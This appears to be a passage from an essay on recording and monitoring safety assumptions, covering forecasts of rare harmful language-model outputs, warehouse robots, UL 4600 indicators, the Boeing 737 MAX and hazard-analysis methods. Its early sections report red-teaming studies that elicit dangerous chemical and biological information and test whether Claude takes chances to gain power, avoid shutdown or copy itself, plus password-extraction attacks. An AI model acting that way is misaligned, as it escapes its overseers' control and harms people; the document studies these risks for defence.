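The developer may have seen no harmful answers in testing, but can still expect a million deployment queries to include one query that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. They used a separate model to write 100,000 queries for each substance, and divided these into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were to produce a particular harmful sentence, or a revealing keyword within it.

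A second set of tests covered misaligned actions. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with each one in place. The questions offered it chances to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

For comparison, the researchers used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries and extrapolates from that curve. Its forecast of the extremes therefore depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

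| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method did better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means being off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their worst-query forecasts for dangerous information were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly misled.

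Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk of the worst query for dangerous information 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Larger evaluation sets also reduced error. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

A particular sentence is a poor proxy for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and checked whether each one contained the keyword. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in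 the evaluation but above it in deployment, the method predicted this 75 per cent of the time.

### Kinds of failure missing from the evaluation

A trend fitted to one kind of failure gives no information about another. In the warehouse's test photographs, one person in 10,000 was lying down. A sample of 1,000 people would have a 90 per cent chance of including nobody lying down, so the ten hardest pictures would probably all show people standing. A line fitted to those ten would predict how the detector handles slightly harder pictures of standing people, but would miss its much greater weakness in detecting people who are lying down.

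Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed this problem mathematically. They divided the error in the forecast for the worst case into four parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − missing-mode term + remainder

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few top-ranked scores. Its average is positive for nearly any practical choice of set sizes, so the forecast tends to be too high, which is the safer direction. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues noticed in another experiment that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. The curvature term depends on whether the tail of the distribution bends, and can make the forecast too high or too low.

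The missing-mode term, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, applies when a rare group of high-risk queries appears in deployment but not in the evaluation. It lowers the forecast relative to the truth and can outweigh the rank term. This can happen without any change in users' behaviour, because the smaller evaluation set can miss the rare group by chance even when both sets come from the same distribution.

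One of their experiments used a grid in which a program had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15 per cent were full of them. On average, the evaluation set contained 0.15 trap-filled layouts and the deployment set contained three. By the Poisson formula, the evaluation set had an 86 per cent chance of containing no trap-filled layouts, while the deployment set had a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one.

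Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores, including reply length and an automated toxicity rating, on WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. The shape of the tail differed between scores and changed with the size of the evaluation set, so no single correction to the forecast would work for all of them.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy changes the model so that the forecast fits it better. During extra training, a program repeatedly splits a pool of tasks at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. It fits the line to the small set, compares the forecasts with the highest scores in the large one, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared differences:

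loss = sum over ranks j of wⱼ × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

The weights wⱼ give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance.

A model can reduce this loss by failing more consistently. In one illustrative run, a model was meant to keep a password secret. Before training, the line predicted a 35 per cent probability that the worst prompt would extract the password, when the true figure was 93 per cent. After training, both figures were about 98 per cent, so the forecast was accurate but the model was less safe. The researchers therefore block any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task, and add a penalty that discourages the model from losing its other abilities.

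With these safeguards, they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on the password game. Most prompts were standard attempts to extract the password, and a few were strings that a search program had optimised to break the model. The researchers tested the model on passwords that were not used in training. The squared forecast error for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself was roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary training against leaks, a statistical correction to the forecast, and the combination of the two each reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 20.

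Ordinary training reduced the leaks just as much, with both methods cutting the worst prompt's leak probability by a factor of about 10^40. But the new method gave a better forecast and disturbed the model less. On ordinary conversations, a standard measure of change in the model's predictions was more than 100 times smaller than after ordinary training.

In the grid, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a statistical correction raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training. The new method also reduced the worst-case loss of performance by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

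Schwarzer and Niekum describe the experiments as deliberately small and the rare groups as synthetic. A trial on a model about 13 times as large, with 8 billion parameters, gave the same ranking of methods but a smaller improvement. A more basic limit is that the training pools contained the rare failures, optimised prompts and trapped layouts, which somebody already knew about and could generate more of. The method may make a known kind of failure easier to forecast, but neither experiment shows that it helps with a kind nobody has thought of.

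### Which assumptions a developer can monitor

The forecast replaces one assumption, that a behaviour is rare, with several others. Each needs its own record.

| Assumption | How it could fail | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Live queries resemble the evaluation queries | Attackers adapt to the model, or businesses find new uses for it | Compare samples of live queries with the evaluation set |
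| The tail is straight | It bends beyond the ten highest scores | Compare the worst live queries with the forecast, and refit the line |
| The evaluation includes every important kind of query | A rare kind is missing by chance | Search deliberately for new kinds; otherwise wait until one appears |
| The test recognises the behaviour | The model gives the same instructions without the keyword | Ask experts to read a sample of answers that passed |
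| Queries arrive independently | Thousands of people copy one successful attack | Count near-identical queries over short periods |
| The model stays the same | The developer retrains it | Repeat the evaluation after each update |

Assuming a straight tail is stronger than assuming that the distribution belongs to the Gumbel family. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution belongs to this family, yet the logarithm of its tail bends downwards. A line through ten points may therefore not fit further out, even when the distribution is in the right family.

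Jones and colleagues propose checking the trend during live use but did not test this. The highest elicitation probability so far would measure how close the model is to the unwanted behaviour. The developer would update the fitted line as queries arrive and use it to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Using live queries would also make the forecast less vulnerable to distribution shift.

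Such a monitor needs a threshold. Exceeding the forecast for n queries is no cause for alarm, because the worst of n queries does so 63 per cent of the time even when the line is exactly right. The chance that the worst of n queries exceeds the forecast for c times as many is about

1 − e^(−1/c)

For c = 100, this is 1 per cent. In the invented example, a developer who had served 10,000 queries could investigate if any of them had an elicitation probability above 1 in 15, the forecast for a million queries. The alarm could come before any harm, since such a query usually produces a safe answer. Checking repeatedly would add false alarms, so the developer should decide in advance when to check.

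The main obstacle is cost, since the service normally generates one answer per query and a monitor that samples 100 would multiply the computing bill. The monitor would also rarely detect a failure whose probability is far below one in 100. Jones and colleagues suggest saving computation by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to rank among those with the highest failure probabilities.

A monitor can check the trend only up to the number of queries already served. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of queries because the line needs to extend only slightly further on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending it by six orders of magnitude.

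Butler and Finelli give an example of how such a step can go wrong. Three separately written programs vote on each decision, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose the true rate of joint failure is one in 100,000 hours, because the programmers made similar mistakes. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure and appear to support independence, although the true rate is more than 300 times the calculated rate.

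A language-model developer faces the same risk when a line fits well up to 90,000 queries. A forecast of high risk is still a good reason to delay a release or fix the model, since a false alarm wastes only time and money. But a forecast of low risk at a billion queries deserves much less trust and should not be the reason for leaving out a detector, because one kind of query missing from the tests could make the forecast wrong by several orders of magnitude.

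## Turning a broken assumption into action

A check on an assumption is useful only if its result changes what somebody does. For example, a sensor that detects a warehouse vehicle driving in the dark protects nobody until the fleet stops.

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that somebody must act to prevent an accident. Her example is the independent safety authority that NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Its design assumed that engineers would wait for its approval. Slower reviews might lead engineers to work around the authority, so she would monitor review times, which could rise before anyone skipped an approval. For assumption B, that no vehicle drives in less than 50 lux, the warehouse could count how often electricians bypass the interlock. A bypass does no harm while the lights are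 on, but it disables the interlock that keeps B true.

### Four responses

Leveson adapts four kinds of response from assumption-based planning. The warehouse could use all of them for both of its assumptions.

| Response | Purpose | Assumption A (people on the floor) | Assumption B (driving in the dark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping action | Keep the assumption true | Fence off the lanes | Cut the motors when the lights go out |
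| Hedging action | Prepare for its failure | Fit a bumper that stops the vehicle on contact | Fit headlights |
| Signpost | Name a future change that will trigger a review | Mechanics start working under the conveyor belts | The vehicles move to another hall |
| Assumption checking | Find out during operation whether it still holds | Count people on the floor every month | Read a light sensor whenever the wheels turn |

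RAND's planners would have called an alarm from the light sensor a signpost too, but Leveson uses the word only for changes that designers can foresee and plan for. Assumption checking also covers unplanned changes.

In a handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the highest priority to enforcing assumptions through design, which leaves fewer to check. They also want the response written before an assumption fails, because people tend to explain away warnings that are stressful or conflict with their other goals. A warehouse manager who would have to stop fifty vehicles in the week before Christmas has a strong motive to believe that the light sensor is just dusty. If the record already requires stopping the fleet, the manager has to break a written rule to keep it running.

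### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, builds this link between measurement and response into the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard requires safety performance indicators to detect from operating data that a protection planned at the design stage may not be working.

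Each indicator has a measured quantity, a threshold and a link to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021) explain why it needs all three in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*. Knowing that a camera misses 1 per cent of objects helps only once somebody works out how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. The smoothness of a car's cornering may matter to passengers, but it is not a safety performance indicator if no safety claim depends on it. Some indicators are leading, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, and others are lagging, such as the number of collisions.

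In the warehouse, an indicator for assumption A could work as follows.

1. **The claim.** The safety case states that the fleet will fail to detect a person lying in a lane less than once a year on average. A allows two such people a year and the detector misses four in ten, which gives 0.8 misses.
2. **The threshold.** The team counts confirmed cases of people on the floor. Six in a year is a breach.
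3. **The breach.** The sixth case comes after nine months and 150,000 vehicle-hours. The team learns that mechanics have begun lying under the conveyor belts, and slows the fleet as the record requires.
4. **The changed claim.** Six cases in 150,000 hours is a rate of eight a year, at which the detector would miss 3.2 people. The old claim is false. To get back to 0.8, the team needs a detector that misses only one in ten, and the safety case must state the new rate and the new miss rate.

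At 95 per cent confidence, six cases are also compatible with a rate of nearly 16 a year, so a cautious team would ask for a detector that misses one in twenty. The team could instead close the lanes while the mechanics work, a shaping action that would make the original claim true again if it succeeded.

Koopman and Kane treat a breach as proof that the claim is false. For a rate, this is slightly too strong, because the fleet would reach six in about one year in sixty even if A were exactly right. The threshold in their example allows for chance. If a safety case permits one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the permitted one, and only the whole fleet's history can show whether there are too many. Such a breach may not require any individual vehicle to act, so they distinguish these indicators from monitors that shut a vehicle down.

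In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat apply the same idea to the parts of driverless factory vehicles. They calculate how far each part's failure rate could rise before the vehicle missed its safety target, and write that limit in a "contract" that points to the relevant part of the safety case. If the observed rate exceeds the limit, engineers revisit that part of the case. In one example, they assume that the control system fails dangerously about four times in 10 trillion hours, and the limit is about 34 times. By the rule of three, confirming that limit would take nearly 900 billion failure-free hours. A single failure in any realistic period would break the contract, so in practice the contract records an impossibility assumption.

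### Updating confidence while the system runs

An ordinary safety performance indicator either refutes its claim or has no effect on it. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) propose a graded version in which good readings raise confidence in a claim slowly and bad readings reduce it immediately.

They describe confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures,

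b = r/n, d = s/n, u = W/n

where n is the total r + s + W, and W is usually 2. The program groups readings from live operation into windows, for example of ten, and calculates the same three numbers for each window. It then updates the claim's numbers, written together as ω, with those of the window, ω_SPI:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

The operation ⊕ pools the two sets of evidence, which amounts to adding their successes and failures. The operation ⊠ then applies a penalty. It moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations in the window, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The simplest formula that fits this description, with b, d and u now standing for the pooled values, is

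b′ = b × (1 − d_SPI), d′ = d + b × d_SPI, u′ = u

Suppose the claim is that the warehouse vehicles detect people standing in the lanes in time to stop. In tests before use, the vehicles succeeded 96 times and failed twice. Once they are in use, ceiling cameras check whether they succeed in each encounter, and the results are grouped into windows of ten.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
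|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | 0.960 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| After a window of ten successes | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| After a window of eight successes and two failures | 0.792 | 0.192 | 0.017 |

Pooling alone would have left belief at 0.950 after the second window, based on a total of 114 successes and four failures. But the second window's own disbelief is 2/12, so a sixth of the belief moves to disbelief. The fleet would then need 57 perfect windows in a row to get back to 0.964.

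The penalty prevents a long good record from masking a sudden change. After a million successes, two failures would barely affect an ordinary average, but under this rule they still remove a sixth of the belief. With windows of 100, they would remove only 2 per cent. However, the belief no longer has a simple meaning as a probability. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that they put a prompt response ahead of exact statistical updating. Their figure is therefore suitable for triggering a response, but an engineer should not multiply it by the number of encounters to estimate how many people the vehicles will miss.

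The demonstration used a driving simulator and a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks. A frame counted as a violation if the model missed at least half of the nearby cones. In one scene the model got several cones wrong, probably because the cones hid one another. Belief in the claim fell, then slowly recovered. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, but a real vehicle would need an independent source for this information. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when they show the same cones.

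Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a fall in confidence persists, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. This delay is reasonable before retraining a model but dangerous before stopping a vehicle. Degrees of confidence are unnecessary for Assumption B, since one confirmed drive in the dark refutes it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 the assumption that pilots would notice a fault and correct it in time failed in a fatal crash, and the aircraft type kept flying for more than four months, until after a second crash. The software involved followed written rules, but many learned systems also depend on a person to notice and correct faults in time.

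The software was MCAS, a flight-control function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX because its new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When either of the aircraft's two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots countered this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

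The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that when Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser includes turning off its electric trim with two cutout switches. Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", which determined how strict the safety requirements were. The assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, and Boeing used them for all its models.

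Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test was easier than a real failure. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause this. On a real flight, the faulty reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB concluded that neither the simulator tests nor the written safety assessment had examined how all these warnings together would affect pilots.

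The first sign of trouble came on a Lion Air flight that landed safely. The two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees, the column shook throughout the flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched the trim off again. After landing, he reported the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew fully countered all but the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

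On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the flight manual. It described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. In Leveson's terms, the directive was a shaping action, meant to make the assumption about pilots true again, but it offered no protection if a crew still failed to respond in time.

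In December 2018, the FAA calculated that if nothing changed, an assumed fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life of about 45 years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). That is an average of one every three years. The FAA uses such calculations to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it, as the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains. Based on this one, it decided to let the MAX keep flying, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. FAA head Steve Dickson later told Congress that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reported.

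On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Its flight data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The data are consistent with the electric trim being on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

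At the average rate in the FAA's estimate, there was only about a 12 per cent chance of another fatal accident in the 132 days between the crashes. The actual forecast for that period was even lower, because the fleet had far fewer than 4,800 aircraft and the directive was meant to reduce the risk. A second crash so soon was therefore evidence that the FAA had estimated the risk too low, that the directive had done little to reduce it, or both.

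The FAA still waited three days to ground the aircraft, as AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) notes. According to Airlinerwatch's *FAA ignored engineers' advice to ground* (2023), a summary of a report by the US transport department's inspector general, FAA engineers suggested grounding it because the crashes looked alike, but officials chose to wait for detailed data. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk at 13 times the FAA's standard, but the engineer never completed it because detailed flight data was lacking.

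Boeing's classification assumed that trained pilots would always respond correctly. The first crash refuted that assumption, but the FAA responded by estimating how many more crews would fail, as if Boeing had assumed only that such failures would be rare. If the record of the assumption had included a threshold of one failed crew and a prepared response, such as disabling MCAS or grounding the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned it, the burden of proof would have fallen on those who wanted to keep flying. Comparing the two sensors would have been a better hedge than revising the manual, because they disagreed by 20 degrees or more on all three flights and the comparison does not depend on the crew.

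The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the MAX with all possible alerts included, and that the FAA develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA's (2020) summary of the aircraft's return to service is dated 18 November 2020 and followed a review of the flight control system that the FAA says took 20 months.

### Measurements without an owner or an assumption

Leveson reports that when the operators at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration, probably to save money, the threshold of the high-temperature alarm was raised to match the warmer conditions, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. The warehouse would make the same mistake if it dimmed the hall to save electricity and reset the light sensors from 50 lux to 20. If the record explains that 50 lux was the light level of the darkest scene in the training photographs, someone has a reason to refuse the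 reset.

The audit had identified most of the practices that led directly to the Union Carbide accident, including leaking valves and bad pressure gauges, but nobody at the company took responsibility for acting on the findings.

Leveson presents NASA's 600 monthly shuttle metrics as an example of collecting a great deal of data in the hope that some of it will prove useful. If a metric isn't linked to an assumption, nobody can say which value should cause alarm or what to do when it appears.

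### Do the records become paperwork?

One objection to assumption records is that they would add to documentation that already gives false comfort, and the case of the Boeing 737 MAX supports it. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. HSToday reported that the inspector general also found that the FAA had followed its own risk assessment process after the accidents. That process lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News*, so following it could not test the most important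 assumption.

Leveson herself gives some of the best support for the objection. In her handbook with Thomas, she describes a "paperwork culture", in which people produce piles of analysis that have little effect on design or operation, often in a group that has little contact with the designers. She also describes a culture of compliance, in which people write long safety cases after the important decisions have been made. She associates both with organisations that have relatively high accident rates, though she bases this on decades of experience rather than a count of companies.

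Safety performance indicators can be abused in the same way. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 leaves it to the creator of a safety case to define "safe". A company could choose thresholds it will never reach and report a perfect record. Even honest measurements can mislead if they concern the wrong hazard. Leveson cites an investigation of incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex, which suggested that companies may feel falsely secure because they track injuries to individual workers instead of the hazards of the chemical process.

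Unlike a general assurance of safety, a record with a threshold can be publicly shown to be wrong. This works only if somebody also checks whether the monitoring is adequate. According to Herd and Heinemann, Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" for this purpose, which are further indicators that challenge the claim that the original ones are adequate. In the warehouse, the team could count the near misses that no indicator had warned of. For each one, Leveson would want to know whether the team had missed an assumption, failed to check it or ignored the result.

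Some evidence also suggests that structured records give operators information they want. Dokas and colleagues used a method based on Leveson's at a drinking-water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 signs important enough to add to their safety system. The trial shows that people found the signs useful, but it does not show that the plant had fewer accidents afterwards.

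The objection is valid for records that nobody acts on, and an organisation can test whether it has any. The warehouse could cover a light sensor on a moving vehicle without telling the shift manager, and time how long the fleet takes to stop.

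## Can a list of hazards be shown to be complete?

The warehouse team has checks for dark halls and for people on the floor, but none for the worker carrying a mirror, whom nobody foresaw. That gap leads to a general argument against relying on monitoring:

1. Monitoring covers only the assumptions that somebody has recorded.
2. People record an assumption only if they have thought of the event that would break it.
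3. No procedure guarantees that people will think of every relevant event.
4. Monitoring therefore cannot by itself show that a system is safe.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that showing a system to be safe requires accounting for each relevant event separately. Direct experience can sometimes show safety instead. If the fleet runs for a year and no vehicle hits anyone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 collisions per 100,000 vehicle-hours. That limit covers all causes, including those nobody has imagined, as long as next year resembles last year.

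But a limit of 1.5 still allows three collisions a year, which no warehouse would accept. No fleet can run long enough to confirm a very low rate, so claims about rare and serious harm must rest on reasoning about causes, and a gap in the list matters for those claims.

### Detectors that need no list of causes

People can monitor for an event they haven't thought of if they have thought of a state it would produce. The light sensor for assumption B reacts to darkness whether the cause is a blown circuit or a tarpaulin hung over the lamps. A bumper that registers any contact, or a log of every unplanned stop, covers an even wider range of causes.

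Nuclear plants rely on the same idea. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes their protection envelopes, which are limits on quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow. A protection system can act on high pressure whatever the cause, without detailed measurements of the reactor core.

This reply works well for unforeseen causes but less well for unforeseen kinds of harm. During the San Francisco blackout, a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance without hitting anything. A contact detector would not have registered the incident, but a log of unplanned stops would have included it. Somebody still has to list the kinds of harm, although that list is much shorter than a list of causes and easier to get nearly right.

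Broad detectors can also respond too late, since a bumper detects the worker behind the mirror only when the vehicle touches the mirror or the worker. Such detectors also miss cases where someone's quick reaction prevented harm. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car's own check finds no problem because the distance was kept, even though the car would have come too close if the pedestrian had stood still.

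Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and emeritus professor at Oregon State University, calls this a counterfactual near miss and says nobody has studied how to detect such cases automatically. He suggests computing them with Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, which gives rules for calculating what would have happened if one thing had been different.

In the warehouse, the team could take a ceiling-camera recording of a worker stepping aside, rebuild the scene in a simulator with the worker standing still, and run the vehicle's software on it. If the simulated vehicle fails to stop, the team has found a near miss. Extending the vehicle's path in a straight line would not show whether it would have hit the worker, because it might have been about to brake. The result also depends on how the simulator represents the scene. If the team left out the mirror, the simulated vehicle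 would have a clear view of the worker and would stop.

### Searching from components and from commands

In a closed system, a procedure can guarantee that people consider every case. A controller with three on-off inputs has eight possible input combinations, and an engineer can check them all. A warehouse is open, because people can carry anything into it. Hazard analysts deal with this by choosing a finite list, such as a list of parts or commands, and working through it item by item.

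In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts write down what each part of a system does, how it could fail, what might cause the failure and how it would affect the rest of the system. They then score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first. In the warehouse, FMEA would identify the clouded lens and the worn brake.

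Some accidents involve no failed part. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry with the engines off, the ferry's movement caused the devices to disable them. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst using FMEA would have considered what happens if the device fails, but every device worked as designed.

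Leveson and Thomas argue that studying parts separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system and the parts interact in simple ways, without feedback loops. They accept that these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical machines, but think they are often false for systems with a lot of software.

FMEA is awkward to apply to a learned people-detector because the team needs to know the circumstances in which the detector misses people, and the parts list doesn't help identify them. An analyst can still enter "misses a person" as a failure mode, and versions of FMEA for software do treat wrong behaviour as a failure.

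System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, works through commands instead. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, look for situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

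In STPA, an unsafe control action is a command that would lead to a hazard in a particular context, under worst-case conditions. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to the brake command on a warehouse vehicle.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The controller does not brake when a person is in the lane ahead |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The controller brakes hard beside a worker while carrying a tall, loose load, which falls |
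| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller brakes only when the person is closer than the vehicle's stopping distance |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller releases the brake while a worker is still crouching in the lane |

A full entry names the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters because a command such as braking is usually safe. Analysts include an entry even if a safeguard exists, because STPA covers the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work.

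This can find hazards that a search of the parts can miss, such as the one involving the crouching worker. A vehicle stops for a worker, who bends to pick up a dropped box. The detector is poor at recognising people near the floor, so it stops reporting anyone, and the controller releases the brake. The camera, the detector and the brake all behaved as they did in testing. The same four kinds apply to people's actions, so they would also cover an electrician who bypasses the interlock for a repair and leaves it bypassed.

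Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete". A command is either absent or present, and if it is present, the problem must lie in the command itself, its timing or its duration. But this argument doesn't show that analysts have identified every context in which a command is unsafe, that their diagram of the control structure is complete, or that they have found every cause in the last step.

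The mirror falls under the table's first row, because the controller does not brake for a person ahead. The analysts would then have to work out what could make an occupied lane look empty, and they would find the mirror only if one of them thought of reflections. Even if nobody did, that row would be enough to justify using a ceiling camera to check for vehicles that fail to brake.

### How much the searches miss

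Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they mention, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Other comparisons have been less favourable to STPA.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which one analyst applied STPA and another applied FMEA to the same system, which warns a driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically. The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched eleven of the STPA hazards, because two STPA entries each covered two from FMEA. Eight hazards were therefore found only by FMEA and eleven only by STPA, although the paper's text gives nine for STPA.

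Of the 30 hazards on the combined list, STPA missed about a quarter and FMEA more than a third. The two methods found much the same types of hazard, including software errors, though STPA gave more detailed causes. Each method had only one analyst, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the methods rather than the analysts.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) used more people with less experience. They divided 21 students into three groups and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. Each group used a different method on each system and had two hours for each task. The methods were STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it.

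Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured each method's recall, meaning the number of software safety requirements it produced divided by the total from all three methods. STPA scored 0.443, FMEA 0.326 and fault trees 0.231. STPA also took longest, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. At least for beginners, this conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's claim about how much time STPA takes.

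These recall figures add up to exactly 1. That would happen if the total counted a requirement twice when two methods found it, or if no two methods found the same requirement. Either way, the figures show that STPA produced the longest lists, but they don't measure what share of the real hazards any method missed.

Professional teams miss hazards too. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) compared two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, had similarly competent safety engineers, and spent almost the same time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours). Independent auditors matched the two hazard lists against each other halfway through the assessment and again at the end. The midpoint figures below leave out optional features that the project later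 dropped.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 56 | 46 |

At the midpoint, contractor 1 lacked 20 per cent of the combined list and contractor 2 lacked 41 per cent. By the end, each lacked just over 10 per cent. Some of the differences arose because the contractors had designed different equipment, and different auditors did the two comparisons. But some of the missing hazards were ordinary ones. One contractor had omitted excessive vibration, and the other inadequate ventilation.

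The contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they both found, and in two cases one rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Most of the large disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design's use of more toxic materials.

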